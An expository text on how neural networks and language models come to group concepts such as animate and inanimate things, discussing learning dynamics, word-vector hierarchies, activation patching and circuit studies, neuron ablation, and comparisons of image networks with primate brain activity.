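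The simulations left it unclear which features of the network and the data were responsible. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, found an exact answer for a simpler network that has a hidden layer but no squashing function. Its prediction is:

ŷ = W₂ W₁ x

Here x encodes which item the network receives, W₁x is the hidden vector, and ŷ is the list of predicted properties. The following example, adapted from theirs, has two animals and two plants.

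| Item | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the correlations between items and properties into separate parts, or modes:

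Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

In each mode, v places the items along one distinction, u lists the properties that go with that distinction, and s is the mode's strength. One mode in the example separates the animals from the plants. Its strength depends on how many properties the items share. The canary has three properties, and it shares two with the salmon and one with each of the two plants. Counting the animals as positive and the plants as negative gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, and the strength is the square root, about 1.73. The mode that separates the canary from the salmon has a strength of only 1, the square root of 3 − 2.

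Let a be how much of a mode the network has learned so far. If the weights start out small and the inputs are uncorrelated, a grows according to:

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. The factor a on the right is there because each layer of weights learns through the other. While both are close to zero, neither can change much, but every gain in one speeds up the other. Growth is therefore slow, then sudden, then slow again as a approaches s. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

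a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

If a starts from a small value ε, the time it takes to come within ε of its final value is approximately:

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

The logarithm changes slowly, so the learning time is roughly inversely proportional to the mode's strength. Without a hidden layer, the equation is τ db/dt = s − b, where b is the amount learned. The learning time is then τ ln(s/ε), which hardly depends on strength. The table gives both times for the example, in units of τ, with a starting value of 0.001.

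| Mode | Strength | Time with a hidden layer | Time without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Animals or plants | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Canary or salmon | 1.00 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Oak or rose | 1.00 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Only the network with a hidden layer learns the broad distinction before the narrow ones. An item's position in that layer along each mode is √a times its entry in v (apart from a rotation, which leaves distances unchanged), so we can calculate how far apart the items are as the clusters form. At time 2.6, the canary is 0.55 from the salmon and 1.26 from the oak. By the end of training, these distances are 1.41 and 1.65. The animals are still closer to each other than to the plants, but they formed a much more distinct cluster partway through training.

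This order of learning also produces temporary mistakes. The first two modes each add to the prediction that a salmon can fly, because some of the items can fly, and so can some of the animals. The prediction rises from near 0 to about 0.38, although no training example showed a salmon as able to fly, and falls back only when the network learns the mode that separates the canary from the salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare this mistake to that of children who believe worms have bones. They also prove that a network without a hidden layer never makes such mistakes.

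Broad classes are not always learned first. If we delete "moves" and "has roots" from the table, the strength of the animal–plant mode drops to 1, and the network no longer learns it before the others. Saxe and his co-authors generated their larger data sets by passing each property down a family tree, with a small chance of a change along each branch, which makes the broad splits the strongest. They also describe patterns of similarity in which a middle level, such as "bird", is learned first.

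Their theory also includes regularities too weak for the network to learn. Suppose a category consists of Kₒ items that tend to share K_f features, in a world of Nₒ items and N_f features. Each of these features occurs with probability p inside the category, and with a lower probability q elsewhere. The category's coherence is:

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

If a category's coherence, C, is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category at all. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of 1.26, which is high enough for the network to learn it. A category of 30 items and 30 features has a coherence of only 0.71, so the network does not learn it, although someone who knew where to look could still confirm it in the data. Thornton's argument does not cover this case, where the statistic exists but the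 network never encodes it.

### The same modes in word counts

These networks learn from lists of properties, while Elman's learned from sequences of words. But we can treat a word's neighbours as its properties. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, did something similar for word2vec, a family of methods (Skip-gram is one) that give each word a vector based on the words it occurs near. They measured how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

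M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated, so M is 0 when the two are equal. WordNet is a database that arranges English nouns by kind, with "owl" under "bird" and "bird" under "animal". On average, M fell steeply with the number of steps d between two words in WordNet, roughly as 1.967 e^(−1.235d). On this curve, M is about 0.17 for "bird" and "fish", which are two steps apart, and about 0.01 for "bird" and "tree", which are four steps apart.

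Nava and Wyart proved that when M falls with distance on a regular tree, the leading modes follow the tree from the top down. In a small tree of organisms, the strongest mode has the same sign for every word, the second separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The modes are ranked by their strength in the finished vectors, not by when they appear during training. In many trees of 15 words, real word2vec vectors matched the prediction much better than shuffled ones. So did the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google.

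Nava and Wyart conclude that such a hierarchy in a language model need not come from a mechanism specifically for handling hierarchies. This is Thornton's argument with a quantitative prediction added, and this time animals do separate from plants in real text. The case is strong for word2vec, because the theory derives the vectors from the counts. It is weaker for Gemma because, although the geometry matches, Nava and Wyart say that extending the theory to how transformers learn is still an open problem. They also left ambiguous words out of their analysis.

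### Word vectors during the training of language models

Saxe and his co-authors' theory is about the course of training, so it is best tested on a model whose developers saved copies along the way. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, used 153 saved copies of Pythia 12B and 186 of another open model, OLMo 7B. They examined the embeddings, the vectors that stand for each word before the first layer processes it. For each copy, they calculated the distances between pairs of words and correlated them with outside measures, such as people's ratings of how similar two words are, or whether the words share a part of speech.

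The correlation with one set of similarity ratings was close to its final value within 10,000 of about 142,000 training steps. In Pythia, the correlations with part of speech, dictionary tags and verb classes peaked about 15% of the way through training and then settled at a lower level. In OLMo, the correlation with part of speech kept rising. Correlations may peak because broad groups are most distinct before the differences within them develop, as in the canary example, but Papadimitriou and Prince did not test this.

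By the end of training, Pythia's embeddings matched ratings of similarity, as between "car" and "truck", much better than ratings of relatedness, as between "car" and "road" (0.56 against 0.21). GloVe, an older method that builds word vectors directly from co-occurrence counts, scored 0.59 for similarity and 0.50 for relatedness. The difference may partly reflect the different texts the two learned from, but it is another sign that a language model's groups can differ from those in simple counts.

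Among the 1,000 most common words, only the top 100 had no correlation with their random starting vectors by the end of training. The others still had some, so part of their final arrangement predates any learning. Common words also settled sooner. Many of them are grammatical words like "the", and Papadimitriou and Prince could not tell whether they settled early because they are common or because of their role in the sentence.

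The study does not directly test whether broad classes come first, because it does not measure animacy or follow a broad class and its subclasses separately. The largest changes after the first 20,000 steps look like a late, narrow refinement, in which rare technical nouns moved closer to their plurals. But rare words appear less often in training, and that alone could explain why they changed late.

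## Whether the groups affect what the network outputs

Word statistics and gradual learning can explain why a hidden layer separates animals from plants or nouns from verbs, but they don't show whether the separation affects the output. There is a simple argument that it must. The next layer receives only the hidden vector, so the network should treat hidden vectors that are close together in much the same way.

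### The argument from closeness

If two hidden vectors are a distance d apart, the weighted sums they send to an output unit can differ by at most |w| d, where |w| is the length of the unit's list of weights. The logistic function is never steeper than 1/4, which limits how far apart the two outputs can be:

difference in output ≤ |w| d / 4

As d shrinks towards 0, so does the difference. (Nicholas Shea's theory of what clusters represent also makes use of closeness.)

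The classic example is NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) gave it a window of seven letters and trained it to produce the sound of the middle one. When the window is centered on the "c" in "a cat", for example, the correct answer is a hard "k". The network had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units. Most of the output units stood for features of speech such as voicing and vowel height. After 50 passes through 1,024 words of a child's informal speech, the network got 95% of the sounds right, and without further training it got 78% right on the next 439 words from the same child.

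*Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (Churchland and Sejnowski, 1990) describes the hidden layer. The researchers averaged the hidden vectors for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound. Typically about 15 of the 80 units were highly active and the rest had little or no activity. A cluster tree of the 79 averages had all the vowels on one side and all the consonants on the other. The vowels grouped further by letter and the consonants mostly by sound, so "p" was very close to "b". The researchers also trained several networks from different random weights. Single units behaved very differently from one network to the next, but every network they analysed separated vowels from consonants.

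NETtalk's mistakes fit the argument from closeness, but the output code could explain them equally well. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that a well-trained network rarely confused a vowel with a consonant, and that a common error was to mix up the "th" sounds in "thesis" and "these". According to the argument from closeness, a hidden vector that is slightly off for one vowel should land near another vowel and produce that vowel's sound. But the network's answer was the sound whose code made the smallest angle with the output vector. Similar sounds have similar codes, so a slightly wrong output will usually yield a similar sound, however the hidden layer is arranged.

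The limit in the formula is also probably too loose to constrain outputs within a cluster. The weights in a trained NETtalk had an average size of 0.8. If all 80 weights into an output unit were that size, |w| would be about 7.2, and two hidden vectors 0.1 apart could produce outputs that differ by at most 0.18. Members of the same cluster are probably much further apart than that. For example, two patterns that share 12 of their 15 highly active units, with every unit at either 0 or 1, are 2.4 apart. The formula then allows a difference of 4.4, but outputs between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1 anyway. NETtalk's outputs do have to differ within a cluster, because "a" and "o" are pronounced differently even though both are in the vowel cluster.

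### Clusters that make no difference

Very close points get similar outputs, but distant points can too. Suppose a hidden layer has two units, and the output unit has a weight of 100 from unit 1, a weight of 0 from unit 2 and a constant of −52.

| Hidden vector | Cluster | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.9) | Upper | −2 | 0.12 |
| (0.54, 0.9) | Upper | 2 | 0.88 |
| (0.50, 0.1) | Lower | −2 | 0.12 |
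| (0.54, 0.1) | Lower | 2 | 0.88 |

When plotted, these points form two clusters 0.8 apart. Yet (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.1) give identical outputs, because the clusters differ only on unit 2, which the output ignores. The output depends entirely on a difference of 0.04 within each cluster, which is too small to notice on the plot until the large weight amplifies it. This has more chances to happen in deeper networks, since each later layer can stretch some distances and erase others.

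Churchland and Sejnowski describe a real network that shows how easy it is to misjudge what hidden units do. Sidney Lehky and Sejnowski trained it to use the shading in an image to work out how strongly a surface curves. Its hidden units helped calculate the curvature, but they came to respond best to bars and edges of light. Many cells in the visual cortex also respond best to bars and edges, which had made it natural to suppose that those cells detect the outlines of objects.

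Units with the same responses can therefore have quite different functions. Churchland and Sejnowski conclude that a unit's function becomes clear only when we also examine its effects on later units. This also applies to clusters, because a tree built from hidden vectors shows which inputs produce which activity but not the weights leading out of the layer.

### Ablation and patching

With one layer of weights between the hidden layer and the output, researchers can inspect those weights, as Bullinaria did. This is impractical with dozens of layers, so they change the internal activity instead.

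Ablation removes a unit, a connection or a larger component, often by setting its activity to zero, and measures how much the output suffers. Patching replaces the activity with activity from another run. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, define it for a component f, a base input b and a source input s:

f(b) is replaced by f(s)

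In practice this takes three steps:

1. Run the network on the source input and save the component's activity.
2. Run it on the base input, but substitute the saved activity when the calculation reaches that component.
3. Compare the output with that of an ordinary run on the base input.

The two inputs should differ only in the distinction under study. Otherwise the patch also carries over other differences, any of which could cause the change in output.

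In the two-unit example, let the base input produce (0.50, 0.9) and the source input (0.54, 0.1). Patching unit 2 moves the point from the upper cluster to the lower one, but the output stays at 0.12. Patching unit 1 moves the point by only 0.04, but the output rises to 0.88. Patching thus identifies unit 1 as the one that changes the output, although unit 2 accounts for nearly all the distance between the two points.

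We could also set unit 1 to zero. The sum would then fall to −52 and the output to almost exactly 0, whichever point we started from. This result would be harder to interpret because unit 1 never takes a value near 0 in normal operation, so we would be testing the network in a state it never reaches.

In an early experiment of this general kind, Sejnowski and Rosenberg added random amounts to all of NETtalk's weights. Amounts between −0.5 and 0.5 had little effect, and larger ones made performance decline gradually. They concluded that no single unit or connection is essential. But they altered the whole network without targeting any distinction, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether the separation of vowels from consonants affected the output.

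### Verbs that call for an animate noun

Punzo and colleagues used patching to study how language models complete paired sentences such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". In each pair, only the verb indicates whether to expect a person or a thing.

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, generated ten sets of words on different subjects. Each set had 20 nouns such as "victim", ten verbs that suggest a person and ten that suggest an inanimate cause, for 20,000 pairs in total. Removing implausible sentences, and words that any of the tested models would split into pieces, left 9,532 pairs.

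They tested GPT-2 Small and three newer models with three or four billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. All four are small by current standards. For each unfinished sentence x, Punzo and colleagues calculated:

score(x) = average logit of animate nouns − average logit of inanimate nouns

A logit is the raw number a model assigns to a possible next word before converting these numbers into probabilities. Each average covered 400 to 450 nouns, so the score did not depend on whether the model favoured "doctor" over "nurse". A model solved a pair if the score was positive for the first sentence and negative for the second.

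The models solved 45% to 50% of the pairs. Punzo and colleagues compare this with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each sentence. But a model that ignored the verb would give both sentences the same score and never solve a pair. A model can also respond to the verb and still fail a pair. For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.1 shift in the right direction but count as a failure.

The models also tended to solve the same pairs. All four solved the same 3,076 pairs, compared with about 485 expected if their successes were independent. Some pairs are clearer than others. "The house was planned by the" and "The house was battered by the" produced very different scores in every model. "The appeal was reviewed by the" and "The appeal was blocked by the" produced similar scores, which is reasonable because judges both review and block appeals.

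### Finding the connections that matter

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and an MLP, a small network with its own hidden layer that processes one word at a time. Every component adds its output to a running total for the word, and later components take that total as input. Punzo and colleagues treated one component's contribution to a later component's input as a connection. They wanted to know how few connections a model needs to produce its preference for animate or inanimate nouns. Researchers call such a set of connections a circuit.

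Qwen has about 690,000 connections of this kind, too many to patch one at a time, so the researchers estimated the effect of each patch from the slope of the output, which is how fast the output changes as the activity changes. An estimate from a single slope can be badly wrong. Suppose a patch would lower a unit's sum from 6 to −6, taking its activation from 0.998 to 0.002. The logistic curve is almost flat at 6, so using the slope there gives an estimated drop of only 0.03. Averaging the slopes at several points between 6 and −6 gives a much better estimate.

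After ranking the connections in this way, they tested sets of them by real patching. They ran the model on the inanimate sentence, copied in activity from the animate one along the chosen connections, and measured how much of the difference this restored:

faithfulness = (patched score − inanimate score) / (animate score − inanimate score)

If the two sentences score 1.2 and −0.8, and patching raises the second to 0.9, faithfulness is 1.7/2.0, or 85%. Punzo and colleagues chose the smallest set they tested that reached 85% on average. The last two columns of the table show how much of the effect was left after they removed the 20 highest-ranked connections, or whichever of the next groups of 20 reduced the effect most.

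| Model | Pairs solved | Connections in the circuit | Left without the top 20 | Left without another 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49.5% | 1,342 | 1% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.7% | 16,806 | 3% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.9% | 4,992 | 6% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 45.1% | 12,017 | 2% | 58% |

Qwen's circuit contained 1.7% of the model's connections, while the other models' circuits contained between 7% and 13% of theirs. Qwen's circuit still had more connections than Gemma's or GPT-2's, so Punzo and colleagues' description of it as much smaller than the rest is true only of its share. In every model, random sets of connections of the same size restored almost nothing. Repeating the search with different sentences found mostly the same connections, and searching again after deleting the circuit found no substitute. The circuits were larger than those other researchers had found for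 tasks such as comparing numbers.

Removing 20 connections can destroy an effect that takes thousands to produce, because the others may depend on those 20. One of the highest-ranked connections in these models leads from the input to the MLP in the first layer. "Removing" a connection here means replacing its activity with activity from the other sentence of the pair, so the first MLP receives "blinded" when the sentence says "examined", and a wrong prediction is hardly surprising. The same change might disrupt any task that depends on the verb, whether or not animacy is involved. The controls don't test this, because they compare different connections on one task rather than the same connections on different tasks.

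All of these results come from pairs the models solved. Punzo and colleagues searched for each circuit using 500 pairs with clear differences in score and tested it on the other solved pairs. The circuits may explain how a model succeeds, but they don't show why it failed on the other half of the pairs or whether the same connections were active in those cases.

### Groups that exist before the first layer

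Punzo and colleagues took the vector for each verb as it enters the first layer and plotted the first two principal components. In all four models, verbs that call for animate nouns were clearly separate from verbs that call for inanimate ones. No other word in the sentence has influenced the vector at that point, so the grouping is already present in the model's stored verb vectors.

The MLP in the first layer was among the most important components in every model, but it added little directly to the preference for animate or inanimate nouns. Researchers can calculate a component's direct contribution because each component adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the logits. MLPs in later layers made most of the direct contribution. The first MLP therefore seems to prepare information about the verb, which later components turn into a preference.

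Clear clusters thus appear at the start of the model, while direct influence on the output appears at the end. The clusters in the first layer don't mean that it has already settled the prediction, and the first MLP's small direct contribution doesn't mean that it is irrelevant.

The information also has to move from the verb to "the", two words later, where the model predicts the noun. The clearest route was in Llama, where one set of heads connected "by" to the verb and a later head connected "the" to "by". The routes were less clear in the other models, and the researchers found none in Qwen. The heads connected much the same words in both sentences of a pair but passed on different information.

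This is good evidence that the models use something about the verb that distinguishes the two groups, but the groups may not be about animacy. Many of the verbs in the inanimate group describe damage, such as "crushed", "flooded", "shattered" and "corrupted", while many in the other group describe deliberate work, such as "inspected", "designed" and "audited". A division between damage and work would look almost the same on the plot. The patches also replaced everything that differs between two verbs, so a test of the clusters themselves would have to move a verb's vector from one group to the other without changing the rest of it.

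These are also clusters of verbs, whereas Elman's animate branch was a cluster of nouns. The experiment does not show whether a model uses the fact that "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "rock".

### How far the circuits carry over

Punzo and colleagues then tested the circuits on related tasks. In one, they used sentences from an existing collection, such as "Amanda was respected by some", with the same nouns as possible endings. In another, they kept their own sentences but used names of people, places and products as endings. In a third, they changed both the sentences and the endings. The table shows how often each circuit preferred the right kind of ending, with the full model's result in brackets.

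| Model | New sentences | Names as endings | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 95% (85%) | 69% (100%) | 5% (86%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% (89%) | 89% (100%) | 17% (94%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% (92%) | 83% (100%) | 47% (84%) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% (84%) | 79% (100%) | 52% (94%) |

They conclude that the circuits often carry over when one thing changes but fail when both change. The first and third columns are weak evidence for this, because every sentence in the existing collection calls for an animate ending. A circuit that favoured animate nouns whatever the verb would score 100%. GPT-2's circuit may have had this bias in the first task, where it outscored the full model, and the opposite bias in the third.

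The middle column is more informative because the sentences still come in pairs. The full models score 100% there only because the researchers again kept just the pairs that each model solved. The circuits restored 91% of the effect in Llama and 79% in Gemma, but only 60% in Qwen and 53% in GPT-2. A new search with names as endings found circuits that overlapped with the old ones. In Gemma, for example, 4,041 of the 4,992 connections were the same. The models therefore seem to use partly shared circuits for common nouns and names, and Punzo and colleagues do not claim to have found the only circuit for animacy.

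### Animacy and the choice of active or passive

A noun's animacy can affect the structure of the words that follow it. English speakers can say "the ball that the girl kicked" or "the ball that was kicked by the girl", and their choice depends partly on whether the nouns are animate. Li, Cong and Francis (2025), in *Beyond Binary Animacy*, compared this preference in people and language models. DistilGPT-2, a compact version of GPT-2, came closest to the human pattern, while GPT-Neo and BERT had rigid preferences. When the researchers prompted newer models with the question, GPT-4o-mini was closer to people than DeepSeek-R1 or the Gemini models of the time. For some models the two methods gave inconsistent results.

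Li and colleagues analysed text corpora and concluded that training data alone could not fully explain the models' sensitivity to animacy. They suggested that representations of animacy emerge in the models, but the experiment measured only behaviour, so it could not locate any. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Animacy Effects on Structure Choice in GPT-2* (2026), by the same three researchers, examines the internals of GPT-2 Small. According to Punzo and colleagues, it identifies attention heads that mediate the effect of animacy on the choice between active and passive.

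This differs from the completion task, where MLPs mattered most and heads mattered much less. One likely reason is that choosing between active and passive requires the model to bring information about an earlier noun to the place where the structure begins, and attention heads move information between words. This finding is closer to Elman's animate nouns than the verb result is, because it concerns the animacy of a noun the model has already received. But a head could pass on how the word "ball" is typically used without passing on any information about whether a ball is alive, so Hanna and colleagues also tested nouns with atypical animacy.

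### Removing the neurons most selective for agents

Some researchers have ablated the individual units that contribute most to a visible grouping. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) studied semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom, when and where. In "The dog took a long walk in the park", the dog is the agent. Agents are usually animate, but a storm that floods a bridge is also an agent in this scheme, so a grouping by role is related to animacy but not identical to it.

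Researchers trained four transformers of different sizes on Wikipedia articles. When they plotted the activity of the MLPs' hidden units, words for agents formed the clearest group, though it overlapped with the groups for other roles. They then found the principal components that best separated the roles and picked the units that contributed most to them, up to 20 per layer. To test whether these "role-selective neurons" mattered, the researchers disabled them, trained the model to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?", and measured the change in its score for the corresponding role.

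Griffiths and Musolesi repeated the test on GPT-2 and Pythia models, this time disabling the neurons after training the part that answers the questions. The table lists the changes in percentage points. A negative number means the model did worse without the neurons.

| Model | Parameters | Agent neurons removed | Time neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own model, Tiny | 0.4 million | −2.9 | −2.4 |
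| Own model, Small | 3.2 million | −1.9 | −4.9 |
| Own model, Base | 18.9 million | +1.9 | −2.4 |
| Own model, Medium | 56.7 million | +14.4 | −4.9 |
| Pythia | 70 million | −8.3 | – |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | −9.4 | −0.5 |
| Pythia | 160 million | −1.5 | – |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| Pythia | 410 million | +0.5 | −1.2 |

In each family, the smallest model needed its agent neurons and the largest did not. The score for agents in Griffiths and Musolesi's Medium model rose from about 10% to 24%, which they interpret as a sign that these neurons had begun to interfere with the task. That gain comes from a single training run, and the scores in this test were very low to begin with, although the same kind of model scored 66% on the whole task.

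The GPT-2 and Pythia results are more reliable because they average five runs and removing random neurons had almost no effect. In these models, the effect of removing agent neurons fell to roughly zero. The one positive figure, +0.5, has a standard deviation of 1.5, so it is not evidence of interference.

The effect may fade in larger models because the experiment removed a smaller share of their neurons. Twenty neurons are about 4% of a layer's MLP in the Tiny model and less than 1% in the Medium one. But the smaller share cannot be the whole explanation, because removing time neurons hurt the larger GPT-2 more than the smaller one.

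Griffiths and Musolesi also removed whole components, and concluded that larger models spread the processing of agents more widely. About two of the four components in the Tiny model accounted for 80% of the effect, compared with 21 of 48 in the larger GPT-2. But as a share of all components, this is a drop from 58% to 44%, so by that measure the processing is slightly more concentrated in the larger model.

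The agent group was still the clearest in the Medium model, even though removing its most selective neurons did no harm there. A group can therefore be visible even when the network does not need the units that contribute most to it. The network may still use the grouping, because activity in thousands of other units may preserve it.

### Changing one direction instead of one unit

If a grouping is spread over many units, it makes more sense to change activity along a direction in the state space. Distributed alignment search is a method that learns which direction to change. For a direction a of length 1, it replaces the base activity f(b) with:

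f(b) + (f(s) · a − f(b) · a) a

This formula replaces the base vector's position along a with the source vector's and leaves everything else unchanged. In the two-unit example, using unit 2's axis as the direction would move (0.50, 0.9) to (0.50, 0.1), and the output would not change. Using unit 1's axis would move the point to (0.54, 0.9), and the output would flip. This kind of intervention could test a cluster more or less by itself, by moving "dog" to the inanimate side without changing its other properties.

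The researcher does not know the right direction in advance, so a training procedure searches for the one that most often makes the model give the source input's answer. Like a probe, this procedure can fit peculiarities of its training examples. Kumon and Yanaka compared it with ordinary patching, which involves no training, on sentences such as "The man knows who the teacher liked". That sentence is complete, but if "that" replaced "who", "liked" would need an object such as "her".

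The learned directions worked on new sentences made from familiar words but failed when the vocabulary was entirely new. Patching gave consistent results in both cases. Even with familiar words, the learned directions had weaker effects than patching on the outputs of the attention layers, so researchers relying on the directions alone would have underestimated how much the early and middle layers matter. The directions were more reliable when Kumon and Yanaka looked for them within single attention heads.

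Patching pointed to three attention heads in the middle layers of Pythia 1B, which mattered across seven constructions of this kind. When the researchers multiplied the activity of these heads by 1.5, the model's accuracy on such sentences in a separate grammar test improved or stayed the same. Accuracy also improved on several other kinds of grammar, so the heads probably help handle sentence structure more generally. The connections that Punzo and colleagues found could likewise serve many purposes besides handling animacy.

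Kumon and Yanaka ran the same analysis on words like "any" and "ever", which need a context such as a negation or a question. Using patching, they found that different components were involved in different contexts, although linguists have tried to explain these contexts with a single principle. A model can therefore behave as if it follows one rule while using several mechanisms.

Earlier work tested learned directions on inputs that differed in animacy, but Kumon and Yanaka point out that some of the output words were the same as in training. A fair test of an animacy direction would use nouns, verbs and answers that were not used to find it.

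## Image networks: being an animal and looking like one

Networks trained to label photographs also separate animate things from inanimate ones, and so do the brains of monkeys and people. Pictures allow a test that is hard to run with words, because an object can look like an animal without being one. A cow-shaped mug, for example, has eyes and a mouth.

### Comparing tables of distances

Comparing a network with a brain raises a matching problem. A layer might have 1,000 units and a brain scan 316 measuring points, and nobody knows which unit should correspond to which point. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced a method of the same name that compares distances instead. (Laakso and Cottrell had already compared artificial networks with one another by their distances in 2000.) The method has three steps:

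1. Present the same items to both systems and record the activity each item produces.
2. For each system, calculate the distance between every pair of items and put the results in a table.
3. Correlate the two tables, pair by pair.

Here is an example with four items and invented activity. The network has two units and the brain scan has three measuring points.

| Item | Network | Brain |
|---|---|---|
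| cow | (0.9, 0.2) | (1, 5, 2) |
| duck | (0.9, 0.4) | (2, 5, 2) |
| mug | (0.1, 0.3) | (4, 1, 3) |
| kettle | (0.1, 0.6) | (4, 2, 5) |

We cannot subtract a list of two numbers from a list of three, but each system gives six distances, and those can be compared.

| Pair | Network | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| cow and duck | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| mug and kettle | 0.30 | 2.24 |
| cow and mug | 0.81 | 5.10 |
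| cow and kettle | 0.89 | 5.20 |
| duck and mug | 0.81 | 4.58 |
| duck and kettle | 0.82 | 4.69 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.99. Most of that comes from the division between animals and objects. If we replace the network's distances with 0 for pairs of the same kind and 1 for pairs of different kinds, the correlation with the brain is still 0.97. A high score may therefore mean only that both systems make the same broad division.

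Most of the studies below measure the distance between two activity patterns as 1 − r, where r is their correlation. This distance is 0 when the patterns rise and fall together and 2 when they are exact opposites.

### The division in monkey and human brains

In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (2008), Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues showed two monkeys and four people 92 pictures of isolated objects, including human and animal faces, bodies, natural objects and artefacts. They measured activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. In the monkeys, they recorded 674 neurons with electrodes. In the people, they used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, to measure 316 points about 2 millimetres across. The monkeys had to keep their eyes on a fixed point and the people had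 to watch for colour changes in a small cross, so neither task involved sorting the pictures.

The monkey and human tables correlated at 0.49. Hierarchical clustering produced very similar trees for the two species, with animate and inanimate objects on separate main branches, and faces and body parts in smaller groups on the animate side. The tables also correlated within each category, at 0.51 for pairs of animate objects and 0.20 for pairs of inanimate ones, so the broad division does not explain the whole match.

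The division was much weaker earlier in visual processing. Kriegeskorte and his co-authors ranked all the distances in each human brain region and compared pairs that crossed the animate boundary with pairs that did not. In the inferior temporal cortex, the crossing pairs ranked 36 percentile points higher on average. In early visual cortex, the difference was 2 to 7 points, depending on the size of the area they included. They also built tables from simple properties of the pictures, such as colour, silhouette and blurred outlines, and none of these tables produced the category clusters.

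The species agreed least on two pictures, an aubergine and the back of a human head. These were also the only two that the human participants described as ambiguous, so the activity may partly reflect what the viewer takes an object to be, though two pictures are not much evidence. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) found in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* that people tend to judge objects as similar if they produce similar activity in this region, although the judgements also contain structure that the activity lacks.

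Researchers then compared the same region, human inferior temporal cortex, with AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012. According to MRC CBU's *Deep convolutional neural net model explains IT object representational space*, a summary from a brain-research unit in Cambridge, the match improved with each successive layer. But it reached the noise ceiling, the best score that noisy brain data allow, only after the researchers remixed the last layers to emphasise the same semantic distinctions as the brain. AlexNet therefore contained the relevant information but weighted it differently from the brain. The match is also not specific to AlexNet's design, since *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* found that very different networks predict this brain region well after training and fitting.

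### Cows, mugs and cow mugs

In ordinary photographs, nearly everything that looks like an animal is one, so a cluster of animate images could reflect either being an animal or looking like one. In *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy* (2019), Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues separated the two properties with nine sets of three pictures. Each set had an animal, an ordinary object, and a look-alike, which was the same kind of object made to resemble the animal. One set, for example, had a cow, a mug and a cow mug.

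They made two ideal tables. In the animacy table, look-alikes are close to ordinary objects and far from animals. The appearance table reverses these distances. The 27 pictures form 351 pairs, and the two tables agree on 189 of them and disagree on 162. Their correlation is therefore only 0.07, so a system could match one table well without matching the other.

The researchers measured human judgement by asking people to arrange the pictures on a screen by similarity, using whatever criteria they liked. The two networks, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, had learned to sort about 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 classes. Around 40% of the classes were animals, but neither network was trained to distinguish animate from inanimate things.

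| System | Correlation with animacy table | Correlation with appearance table |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.55 | −0.01 |

People grouped the cow mug mainly with the ordinary mug but also took its resemblance to a cow into account. The networks grouped it with the ordinary mug too, with no sign that the resemblance affected the grouping.

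The brain scans gave the opposite result. Sixteen people viewed the pictures in a scanner while answering either "does this image depict a living animal?" or "does this image look like an animal?" During both tasks, activity in the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, which overlaps with the region in the 2008 study, matched the appearance table better than the animacy table. Even when people had to report that a cow mug was not a living animal, the mug produced activity more like that for animals than for ordinary objects.

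The rear part of the region matched only the appearance table. The front part matched both tables, though appearance more strongly, and showed a small difference between look-alikes and real animals. In the front part, a cow mug was closer to the cow than to the other animals, but not reliably closer to the mug than to the other objects. In human judgements and both networks, the cow mug was closer to both the cow and the mug than to the other animals and objects.

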